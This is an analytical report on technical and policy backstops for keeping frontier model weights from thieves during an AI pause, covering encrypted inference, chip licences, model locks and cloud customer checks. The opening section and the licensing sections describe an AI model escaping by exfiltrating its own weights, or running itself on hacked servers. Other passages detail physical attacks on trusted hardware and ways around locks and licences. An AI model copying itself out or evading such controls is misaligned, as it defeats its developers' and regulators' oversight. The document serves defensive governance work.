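Encryption also makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself. A model running in a trusted execution environment can produce text, but has no more access to its own weights than any other user of the server. To escape, it would have to find a flaw in the loading program or break into the key service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company may limit how much data can leave the servers that hold readable weights. Sixteen H100s running Mistral Large 4 produce about 20 KB of text a second. If outgoing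 data were limited to that rate, a model that used a flaw to send out its weights in place of its answers would take about 20 months to send all 1,050 GB. The limit has to apply to the whole data centre, because an operator with 1,000 H100s can run 62 copies, which could finish in ten days if each leaked a different part.

### Why the encryption has to come first

A stolen, readable copy of the weights is an ordinary file that the developer cannot alter. Even if the developer encrypts its own copies, replaces every key and removes every chip from the list of licensed chips, the stolen file will still run on any hardware with enough memory. Encryption therefore cannot contain readable copies stolen before the scheme began.

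If the thief has only an encrypted copy, the developer can re-encrypt its own copy under new keys and destroy every copy of the old ones. The stolen file then can't be decrypted, unless the thief already has the old key or a copy survives in a forgotten backup. This is as close as a developer can come to recalling a model. Switching to new keys without destroying the old ones protects only future copies, because anyone who obtains the old key can still decrypt the stolen file.

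Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may store encrypted weights until they can decrypt them, whether by breaking into the key service, using advances in code-breaking or using a quantum computer. A quantum computer would threaten the encryption of the weights less than the public-key step, in which the key service sends out the data key. A thief who had recorded that exchange and copied the encrypted file could then open the file years later. This matters little to a company whose model will soon be out of date, but a pause may last decades, so the regime should require algorithms designed to resist quantum computers from the start.

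### Readable weights in training

Developers usually encrypt a model for deployment only once they have finished training it. Until then, the weights are readable on the training cluster and in the copies developers save during training. A thief who takes one of these copies can read it without a licensed chip.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The developer can also train inside trusted execution environments, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. Alternatively, it can guard the training cluster as well as possible and destroy all readable copies once the encrypted version is ready. The second option is much easier, but any copies stolen during training would still be readable.

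A pause would help because it removes the main reason for keeping readable weights. Once training has stopped, a developer can move its most dangerous models into encrypted storage and let inspectors watch it erase the remaining readable copies. Some researchers would still need to look inside the models, for example to study their safety, and would have to work in a protected environment. Inspectors could confirm that the developer had wiped the disks it showed them, but they could not prove that nobody had made another copy first.

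### People who can release the key

Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights without breaking the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service with the same cloud provider. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account finds the encrypted file, changes the rule about who may decrypt it, and decrypts it. A bribed employee with the same access could do the same. The cloud provider could also bypass the rules, since it runs the machines.

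Developers can run the key service on their own machine, which removes the cloud provider's control but means building and securing the service themselves. The third option is to run the key service inside a trusted execution environment as well, so that nobody sees the master key. RAND's recommendations for protecting models against state attackers effectively require this option. It is harder to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

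The key service can also stay offline except when a server needs to load the model. This gives an intruder less time to misuse it and lets a person approve each release of the key. Its practicality depends on how often servers restart. Meta reported one failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 H100s would have a failure about every two days, and staff could easily approve each restart by hand. With 100,000 chips, there would be two failures an hour, and staff would soon be approving requests without checking them.

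### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Anyone who extracts a licensed chip's private key can make an ordinary computer imitate that chip. The key service then sends the data key to a machine that does not protect the key or the weights. A single successful imitation is enough to expose the weights, and removing the chip from the list afterwards does not encrypt them again.

In autumn 2025, academics showed that someone who can open the server can carry out this kind of attack for under $1,000. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of equipment to defeat protections in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed two other attacks, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*. *WireTap* extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. *TEE.fail* did this on newer Intel and AMD machines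 and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the main processor next to the AI chip.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for products usually meant to protect a customer's data from a cloud company's software and staff. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to ensure that attacks are not "economically or logically viable", as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. For a state that wants a frontier model during a pause, almost any attack is economically viable. RAND asks for protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels, and the processors the academics attacked don't provide it.

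These attacks matter much less if the key service accepts only individually listed chips in guarded buildings, because an attacker then has to get to one of those chips first. Commercial services often check only that a chip is genuine and runs approved software, so an attacker can buy a server of the right type, extract its key at leisure and request the weights from anywhere. The blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where it runs. So a developer that wants to protect a dangerous model should run it in a few well-guarded places, even if this means slower service for distant customers.

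### What was in use by 2026

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services on trusted execution environments, and estimates about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch their own by mid-2027. The main promise to users is that the company can't read their conversations. Trusted execution environments can also protect weights, but a company that uses them for privacy has not necessarily encrypted its models against its own staff. Outsiders may also struggle to check such promises. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, finds Google's assurances difficult to verify.

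Anthropic has been more explicit about protecting weights. Not all of its AI chips fully support confidential computing, so it described a design in which a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips. This program accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The features needed to share encrypted memory with the AI chips were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers for physical security for now. It said it was "still early in this work".

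Trusted execution environments slow a model only slightly once it is running. Nutanix reports a slowdown of 0–7% for large models in steady use, but 45–70% for work that involves a lot of loading. A 7% slowdown would reduce the 5,000 tokens a second from 16 H100s to 4,650. An operator who loads a model once and runs it for weeks would hardly notice the slowdown. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype AI chip that protected the weights with a slowdown of about 3%.

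Purely mathematical protection is far slower. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so no hardware would hold readable weights. *OpenPcc* reports that one such system generates about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the roughly 3 million tokens of output in one simulated network attack would take almost six months.

Older chips are a bigger practical obstacle than speed. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) compared ten AI chips and found trusted execution environments in only two, the H100 and H200. The A100 has none, so a strict key service would never release a model's key to the 50 A100s that fall below a limit on computing power. But developers would also have to stop running their protected models on millions of older chips, including some of their own. Large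 clusters raise further problems. In a conference talk, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan says security experts still need to work on attestation and key management at scale, secure links between chips, and protection of the chips' memory.

### Models that work badly on the wrong hardware

Other researchers have tried to change the model itself so that it gives poor answers on hardware it was not meant for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such "model locking" among its proposed technical controls for a pause, along with chips that cannot run anything without a licence.

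Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, trained models together with a secret key that is built into authorised chips. In these locked networks, the output of internal units depends on the key as well as on their inputs and weights, so the trained weights work properly only on a chip that has the key. Anyone may download the model, but without the key, accuracy fell by between 73% and 80% across the networks and datasets they tested. They also report that the lock resisted an attacker who tried to retrain the model.

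The method has two drawbacks as a backstop. According to *Older and Wiser* (2024), a later paper on locking, it requires changes to the chip's circuits for multiplying and adding, so it can't protect models on chips already in data centres. The developer also has to know the key during training, as *RBNN* (2021) points out. That makes it hard to lock a finished frontier model, and relocking it for different chips would presumably require more training.

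Clifford and colleagues tested locks that work on existing chips. Their "soft" locks exploit differences in the number formats and shortcuts that chips support. They train the model a little more, with two goals at once:

loss = error in the authorised format + λ × (ε − error in the unauthorised format)²

The first part rewards accurate answers in the authorised format. The second pushes the error in the other format towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how much the second part counts. On authorised hardware, one locked image classifier recognised 76% of images across 100 categories, the same as before it was locked. On unauthorised hardware it recognised about 1%, no better than guessing. Locks between formats with different numbers of bits also worked fairly well, and accuracy fell from about 90% to between 10% and 30%. When both formats had 8 bits, the lock failed, and accuracy dropped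 to 47–50% even in the authorised format.

A thief has several ways around a soft lock. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of some locked models after about five passes through the training data, although others never fully recovered. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes undid much of the damage. The simplest way is to imitate the authorised format in software, which gives the correct answers at about half the speed, so the thief would need 32 H100s to do the work of 16. If software improved by 50% a year during the pause, those gains would make up for the lost speed in less than two years.

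A soft lock might be more useful for stopping compression. If a developer could make its model fail when compressed to 4 bits, a low memory limit would keep the model off many more unregistered sites. This is speculative because Clifford and colleagues tested small classifiers. A thief with enough hardware could also retrain the model to remove the lock.

The "hard" locks are closer to encryption. The developer measures a physical property of the authorised chip and uses the result as a key to scramble the weights. With the right key, a small test model kept its accuracy of 95.4%, and with any other it scored 10%, the same as guessing. The weakness is that the key can be short enough to find by trial and error. One method counts how many clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, which gives a key of at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. Trying them all on the test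 model would take one processor between four days and five weeks, depending on how the developer scrambled the weights.

A thief would usually not need to guess the fingerprint, because the method identifies the type of processor and not the individual card. Two pairs of Nvidia cards in the tests had identical fingerprints. This kind of lock keeps a model off the wrong type of chip, but a thief can buy the right type. Tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory give a better fingerprint, which can provide more than 256 bits and identify a single chip. Clifford and colleagues say that none of the locks provides security by itself, and that they are not meant to stop an attacker who has physical access to an authorised chip. For that, they recommend combining the locks with trusted execution environments.

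### Who would hold the keys between rivals

So far the developer has controlled the key service. This protects its model from thieves but gives no assurance to other countries, because the developer's government could order it to release the key to a secret data centre. Under an agreement between the United States and China, neither side would accept a key service run by the other. An international body could run it, but its staff and computers would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

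The parties could instead split each key among several holders. OpenAI mentions a standard method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the operators of some of the internet's most sensitive keys use. If the key is the number 7, the parties can take the line y = 7 + 4x and give each of three holders one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the y-axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the y-axis anywhere. With a curve of higher degree, more holders must combine their points. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic.

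If the United States and China each held a share of the key and the key service needed both, neither could load the model on new chips without the other's consent. The holders would have to combine their shares inside a trusted execution environment, because anyone who saw the complete key could keep it. The arrangement would also give each side a veto over the other's use of its own models. If hospitals and banks depended on an American model, China could disrupt them by refusing to approve restarts, and Washington would probably never agree to that. Adding a third holder and requiring only two of the three shares would remove the veto, but each side would then worry that the third holder favoured the other. Split keys seem most realistic for a small number of dangerous models that few people use.

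Even this would not constrain the country that trained the model if it had secretly kept a readable copy. The split protects against theft of the encrypted copies, and against later cheating by a developer that has destroyed all its readable ones.

Rivals also have to trust the chips. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that Tencent offers confidential virtual machines, as Google and Microsoft do, so both China and the United States have experience with the technology. But every attestation depends on the chip's maker, which could sign a false identity for a chip if its government told it to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist well-resourced states.

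The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes mechanisms for AI chips that all parties could inspect, with open designs and protection against tampering even by states. In one version, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such mechanism in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Until such a mechanism exists, each side would have to station inspectors at the other's licensed data centres to check that nobody opens the servers and that only listed chips request the key.

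## Chips that stop working without a licence

A licensed chip stops when its permission runs out, whatever model it is running. Licensing could therefore restrict even a thief who has a readable copy of the weights, when encrypting the model's file no longer helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. After that, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

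To serve as a backstop, the chip has to shut down completely when its licence runs out. If 16 H100s only slowed to 1% of their normal speed, they would still run Mistral Large 4 at about 50 tokens a second, or 4.3 million a day. That is more than four times the earlier estimate for help with a pathogen.

### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence that existing chips could receive through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The licence is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the regulator, and its owner can load the licence from a small file.

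The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles it allows. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock.) The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key for checking the signature. The chip then works like this:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer has signed the firmware. If not, it does not start.
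2. The firmware looks for a licence with the right chip number, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any the chip has already used.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip returns an error message and does no computation.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

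Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in just under a week. Petrie chose cycles because all AI chips can count them and because the count closely tracks running time, which is enough if the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chips' identity numbers and anything else it requires, such as their location and purpose. Most of the regulator's work is deciding who should get a licence, since signing them takes little computing power. Weekly licences for all 20.2 million frontier AI chips would require about 33 signatures a second, which a few ordinary computers could handle.

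Petrie estimated that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. The firmware could be on existing chips within a year, while a more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. The firmware and the new chips could use the same licence files, so a regulator could start with firmware and switch later.

### Ways around the licence

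An owner could try to install older firmware that doesn't check for licences. Many chips have rollback protection, a counter that can only go up and that sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Rollback protection works only after the owner has installed the new firmware and raised the counter.

An owner could also try to reuse a licence. The safest record of used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and burns one for each licence, weekly licences would use them all in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers down.

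Longer licences also delay the shutdown. If 16 H100s were attempting 29 network attacks a day and had 18 days left on their licences when the regulator refused to renew them, they could attempt about 520 more. The owner may also have saved up licences, since those that allow a set number of clock cycles have no expiry date. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

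The firmware version does not protect against physical tampering with the chip, for example with the wires that feed the meter. Petrie notes that such attacks may need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That is more reassuring about training than about inference, which needs far fewer chips. If a skilled technician needs a day per chip, 1,000 chips take almost three years, but the 16 needed to run a stolen copy of a model like Large 4 take just over two weeks.

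### Why a valid licence doesn't mean a lawful model

The meter in Petrie's design counts cycles the same way whether the chip is running a stolen model or a lawful one. A criminal group could get a licence by posing as a small software company. An AI system that breaks into a company's servers could run on that company's valid licences. A member state could cheat by having its own regulator sign licences for its hidden chips, unless the agreement also requires another country's signature.

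A limit on the total number of operations would not help much either. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof caps of this kind to stop large training runs. But one attempt at AISI's network with a 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, so a cap of 10^24 would allow 250,000 attempts.

An ordinary licence lets the regulator act on evidence from elsewhere. If police or a whistleblower report that a company is running a stolen model, the regulator can refuse to renew the licences for the company's chips without finding the building they are in. It can do the same for chips that inspectors discover are missing. Licences could also cover groups of chips too small to require registration, because each chip needs its own licence.

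### Chips that run only approved models

A stricter chip would run only models that a regulator had approved. The regulator would compute and sign a fingerprint of each approved model's weights. When someone loaded a model, the chip would compute the fingerprint of the weights it received and halt unless it matched a signed one. Each of 16 H100s holds about 66 GB of Large 4, so the check would take about half a minute at an assumed 2 GB a second.

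The signed list has to contain the models that may run. A thief could evade a list of forbidden models by changing a single weight slightly, which would give the model a completely different fingerprint.

Making sure that every model goes through the check is much harder. Weights are just numbers, and the code that multiplies them is similar to the code in weather forecasts and physics simulations. If the chip accepts any program its owner writes, a thief can write one that loads the weights as ordinary data and skips the check. The chip would therefore have to accept only approved programs, as a games console does, and none of those programs could let users multiply large tables of their own numbers. That would rule out most research and software development.

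A regime might get around this by limiting most customers to chips that only run signed models and keeping general-purpose chips in monitored data centres. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips, and chips limited to selected AI tasks, among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

Someone would also have to decide which models to sign. If owners could sign their own models, the thief would sign the stolen one. A regulator would need reference copies of closed models to compare with each submission, and those copies would be a tempting target for theft. The regulator might still approve a smaller model that the thief had distilled from the stolen one, because its weights would be new. Companies often adapt open models to their own data, and every adapted version would need another signature.

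If all of this worked, signed-model chips would stop two of the users that ordinary licences miss. The criminal group could not run the stolen model on chips it had licensed for another purpose, and the AI system could not load itself onto a hacked server. That may justify the inconvenience if one escaped model is dangerous enough, but the inconvenience would be hard to justify for AI in general.

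### Location, links and shut-off

Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, citing Brass and Aarne among others, servers in several parts of the world time a chip's replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets it back within 10 milliseconds, signed with the chip's private key, the chip must be within 1,000 km. China is about 2,000 km away at its nearest, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer.

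An owner could defeat the check by extracting the private key and using it on a computer in Singapore. The check alone also doesn't stop a chip from working, though a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that fails it. Even then, a gang running a stolen model in a permitted country would pass.

Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips would slow training far more than inference, because training has to send much more data. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside. If training a model the size of Large 4 sends two bytes per weight, each update is 2.1 TB. At 10 MB a second, sending one update takes 2.4 days, so 10,000 updates would take 67 years. The same link could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second, about 60 times as many as 128 H100s running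 the model are likely to generate.

Better training methods could weaken this limit. If the groups exchanged updates once every 100 steps and compressed each one sixteenfold, the same run would spend 15 days on communication. A limit of 1 MB a second would raise that to five months and still allow 250,000 tokens a second.

Such a limit on traffic between groups of chips does not affect a stolen model that fits within one group, because it is designed to let inference continue. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed groups of chips among their proposed mechanisms, and much smaller groups could hinder inference. If each group had only eight H100s, Large 4 at 8 bits would have to span two groups, which would pass intermediate results between them for every token. With layers as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, each token would require sending 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB. At 1 MB a second, only 70 tokens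 could cross each second, and one attempt at AISI's network would take about 32 hours. However, lawful users of large models would suffer the same slowdown, and a thief could avoid it by using the 4-bit version, which fits on eight H100s.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor in a self-destructing enclosure, could enforce several of these rules on the same chip. According to Scher and Thiergart, it could control which other chips that chip exchanges data with. It could also save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with what the owner has declared, which might expose a stolen model even when the licence was valid. Koopmanschap and Barten add that devices outside the chip might work for older chips with no security features, but it is an open question whether they can cover every case.

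A chip with a remote shut-off, or kill switch, runs until it receives a command to stop. A thief can defeat a simple version by unplugging the network cable, but a licensed chip that loses its connection stops when its licences run out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a declared data centre also has the cruder option of cutting the power to every chip from a single point. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that they compared, four include kill switches and three include firmware licences.

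The readiness estimates below come from Petrie and from Scher and Thiergart, except those for signed models, location checks and shut-off, which are rough judgements.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main cost | Security it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence in firmware | About a year | Regular renewals | Signed firmware, rollback protection and a secret regulator's key |
| Offline licence in hardware | Two to four years, new chips only | New chip designs | The same, plus resistance to physical tampering |
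| Signed models only | Probably many years | Approval of every model and program | Control of all software on the chip |
| Location checks | Basic software in use | Timing servers in many countries | The chip's private key |
| Link limits | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors on site and less flexible clusters | Monitoring of every cable |
| FlexHEG | Under two years for one version | An extra processor and enclosure for each chip | An enclosure that detects any attempt to open it |
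| Remote shut-off | Power cuts possible now, chip commands need new firmware | Risk of wrongful or hostile shutdowns | A working connection and a secret command key |

### How long unlicensed chips would remain

None of this restricts chips already in use until someone updates or replaces them. Petrie reads Nvidia's documentation as implying that the H100 has the security features a firmware licence needs, but it is unclear how much secure memory the chip has left for recording used licences. Governments could require owners to install the update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips.

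Operators of declared data centres would probably install the firmware update, but smugglers would not, and a chip that never gets it can run on its old firmware for as long as it works. Inspectors may also have trouble checking who has installed the update. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can verify a chip's firmware by remote attestation, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200.

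A rough calculation shows how fast licensed chips could take over if nobody updated the old ones. It assumes that every new chip needs a licence from the first day and that production stays at 6.9 million chips a year, the figure implied by the smuggling estimate for 2026. The average new chip counts as two old ones for inference, which seems reasonable because a B200 reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100. Chips of all ages fail at the rate Meta reported, once per 50,000 hours, which comes to 0.175 failures per chip per year. After t years:

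- **Old chips left:** 20.2 million × e^(−0.175t)
- **New chips in use:** yearly production × (1 − e^(−0.175t)) ÷ 0.175
- **Licensed share of capacity:** 2 × new ÷ (2 × new + old)

After two years, this gives 14.2 million old chips and 11.6 million new ones, so licensed chips would provide 62% of the world's inference capacity. The second row of the table shows the result if a pause regime caps production at a tenth of the current level.

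| Chips made per year | Licensed share after 2 years | Licensed share after 5 years | After 5 years if no chips fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 million | 62% | 85% | 77% |
| 690,000 | 14% | 35% | 25% |

A production cap limits total computing, but it also means unlicensed chips make up most of that total for much longer. The real shares without a cap could be higher, because the 6.9 million figure covers only American companies' plans for one year and output has been growing.

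For a backstop, the number of old chips still working matters more than their share. In both rows, 8.4 million would still work after five years if Meta's failure rate held. Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. At the same failure rate, about 275,000 of these would still work after five years, enough to run some 3,400 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model. Failures would take 31 years to reduce the 660,000 to 2,800, which is enough for 1,000 attempted attacks a day with that model.

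Chips that run without a licence would also become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the regulator. Data centres normally sell or scrap their old chips when better ones arrive, and many of these could end up on a black market. The regulator should buy them back or supervise their destruction.

Waiting for the hardware version would make all of this harder, because three more years of production at the current rate would add 20.7 million unlicensed chips and roughly double the existing stock. This is a strong argument for Petrie's plan to start with an imperfect firmware licence.

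### American bills, Nvidia and China

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, but not licences to run them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had advanced the main bill, the Chip Security Act (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

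A June version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. An earlier draft from July 2025, also published by the committee, accepted software and hardware mechanisms such as location checks based on signal delay. It also accepted periodic on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips, so an exporter might have been able to comply without any new technology.

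In December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence act. Both chambers still had to pass the act, as they have every year for half a century. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These provisions would make a missing chip easier to notice but would not stop it from running.

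Nvidia has strongly opposed anything that would let an outsider stop its chips. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such built-in controls would be a gift to hackers and would undermine trust in American technology. The company has changed its position much more on tracking. Eastland notes that an industry group Nvidia belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence service as optional when it announced it in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that the company had made the service compulsory for Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted to become official partners.

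*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia extended the requirement on 30 November 2026 to all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The service then covered more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million. Its software only reads data from the machine and cannot change the machine's settings. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that do not comply.

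China objects even to measures weaker than a licence. The investor site Parameter reports that Beijing responded to Nvidia's tracking software by warning the company against adding vulnerabilities to its products, and that officials blocked Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's hardware after security reviews. China seems very unlikely to accept chips that stop working when an American regulator declines to sign a licence. A scheme in which China also signs the licences would be different, but there is no public sign that either government has proposed one.

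### The case against licensed chips

Whoever issues the licences could abuse them. The United States could stop another country's AI chips during a trade dispute by not renewing their licences. Petrie suggests that several regulators should sign each licence, or that the chip should accept signatures from, for example, two-thirds of an approved group. Requiring both the United States and China to sign would create the same mutual veto as splitting the encryption keys. A group decision would be safer, as long as no single country controlled enough votes to decide the outcome.

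Storing licences on the chip would also help. A country with 90 days of licences in reserve would have three months to negotiate if it lost its supply. But a thief with 16 licensed H100s would have the same three months, enough for about 2,600 attempted network attacks. The regulator could give long reserves to declared data centres, where inspectors can cut the power, and short ones to small owners whom nobody monitors.

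Another worry is that the licensing system would be a single point of attack. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let people tamper with it, and users trusted it less because the government had access. The Clipper Chip is a fair warning about chips built for government access, and a licence scheme could have similar flaws.

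The danger is smaller with licences than with kill switches, however. Someone who stole a kill switch's command key could shut down every chip that received the command, while a thief with the licence key could only issue extra licences. This would defeat the backstop but wouldn't disrupt lawful users. An attacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to block renewals until the reserves ran out, which gives the regulator time to restore the service. The manufacturer's firmware key is a more serious weakness, since a thief could use it to sign malicious firmware, but that risk exists even without licences. Petrie wants outside researchers to try to break the system before anyone relies on it.

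Licences could also push buyers towards chips that don't need them. If only American chips required a licence, Chinese manufacturers could advertise theirs as free of foreign control. Petrie answers that licences might allow companies to sell chips to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude, and for those customers a licensed chip may be better than none. Similarly, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking if it helped customers get approval.

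This is a good reply for a company in Malaysia with few alternatives, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry and has already turned away Nvidia hardware. A pause regime that controlled the few factories making advanced chips and memory could require licences on all new advanced chips, leaving buyers no unlicensed ones. Until China agrees to such a regime, an American licence would mostly restrict customers who are already willing to buy American chips.

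## Customer checks by cloud providers

Someone with a stolen model can rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider instead of buying them, and those chips would already have whatever licence the regime requires. To keep a thief from renting them, the regime can require providers to check who their customers are and, in some schemes, what they are using the chips for. These are called know-your-customer checks, after a duty that banks have long had.

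*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' know-your-customer rules to AI chips. The scheme is aimed at companies that train new models and excludes inference. The duties it lists would also work for a stolen model, but its threshold would not.

### What the check would have to do

A provider that followed Egan and Heim's design would do six things for every customer above a stated amount of computing:

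1. Identify the company from its proof of incorporation, registered office and list of directors, and compare these with government registers.
2. Identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control the company or own at least 25% of it, by name, date of birth, nationality, home address and official ID number.
3. Ask what the chips are for, and whether the customer will sublet them.
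4. Keep records of what it provided or refused, and watch for changes, such as an order far larger than the stated project needs.
5. Report customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from.
6. Cut off access when the government tells it to.

The second step addresses shell companies. If five partners own 20% each, none reaches the 25% threshold, so the provider also has to ask which of them runs the business. This works against a gang with one careless front company but does little against a state, which can issue real passports and register real companies for its agents.

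For a regulator, the main advantage of renting is that the provider can cut off access. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to the US Commerce Department, points out that a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot stop an exported chip from working. If the customer is running a stolen model, the provider should also freeze the customer's storage, since it probably contains a copy of the weights and may show where they came from.

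Providers might not comply with these requirements unless regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and most banks ignored them. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

### Why a limit set for training misses inference

Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which came from a US executive order of October 2023. They assume that training uses 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching the threshold then takes 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of one chip's time, or about 70 million chip-hours. At their price of $5 per chip-hour, that costs $350 million. A provider would have to supply 48,000 H100s for two months, so it would know who was paying.

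Sixteen H100s, the smallest group that can comfortably run a model the size of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits, cost $80 an hour at the same price, or $1,920 a day. If a model running on them attempts 29 network attacks a day, each attempt costs about $66. AISI's best run with an earlier model cost a similar amount, $80.

The $5 price is from late 2023, and H100s are probably cheaper to rent now that newer chips are available. They are unlikely to cost much less than $1 per hour, because the $500,000 purchase price of 16 H100s, spread over four years of constant use, is about 90 cents per chip-hour before electricity, buildings and staff. Even a true price one fifth of that in the table would not change the comparison between the rows.

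| Use | H100s | Rent for 30 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Total processing performance (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model the size of Large 4 | 16 | $57,600 | 500 years | 0.25 million |
| One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model | 80 | $288,000 | 100 years | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 attempted attacks a day, Large 4 | 560 | $2 million | 14 years | 8.9 million |
| 1,000 attempted attacks a day, 5-trillion model | 2,800 | $10 million | 2.9 years | 44 million |
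| Training run at the threshold | 48,000 | $173 million | 2 months | 760 million |

The fourth column generously assumes that the provider counts inference towards the limit, at the same 40% utilization. Heim and Egan want providers to set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A gang that rented 16 H100s would take 250 years to reach the first warning.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access uses a better kind of limit for this purpose. It counts the computing power a customer can use at one time, so a thief reaches the limit on the first day or never. But the limit is about 750 H100s, which is enough to run 46 copies of a model the size of Large 4. The campaign of 1,000 attempted attacks a day would stay well below it.

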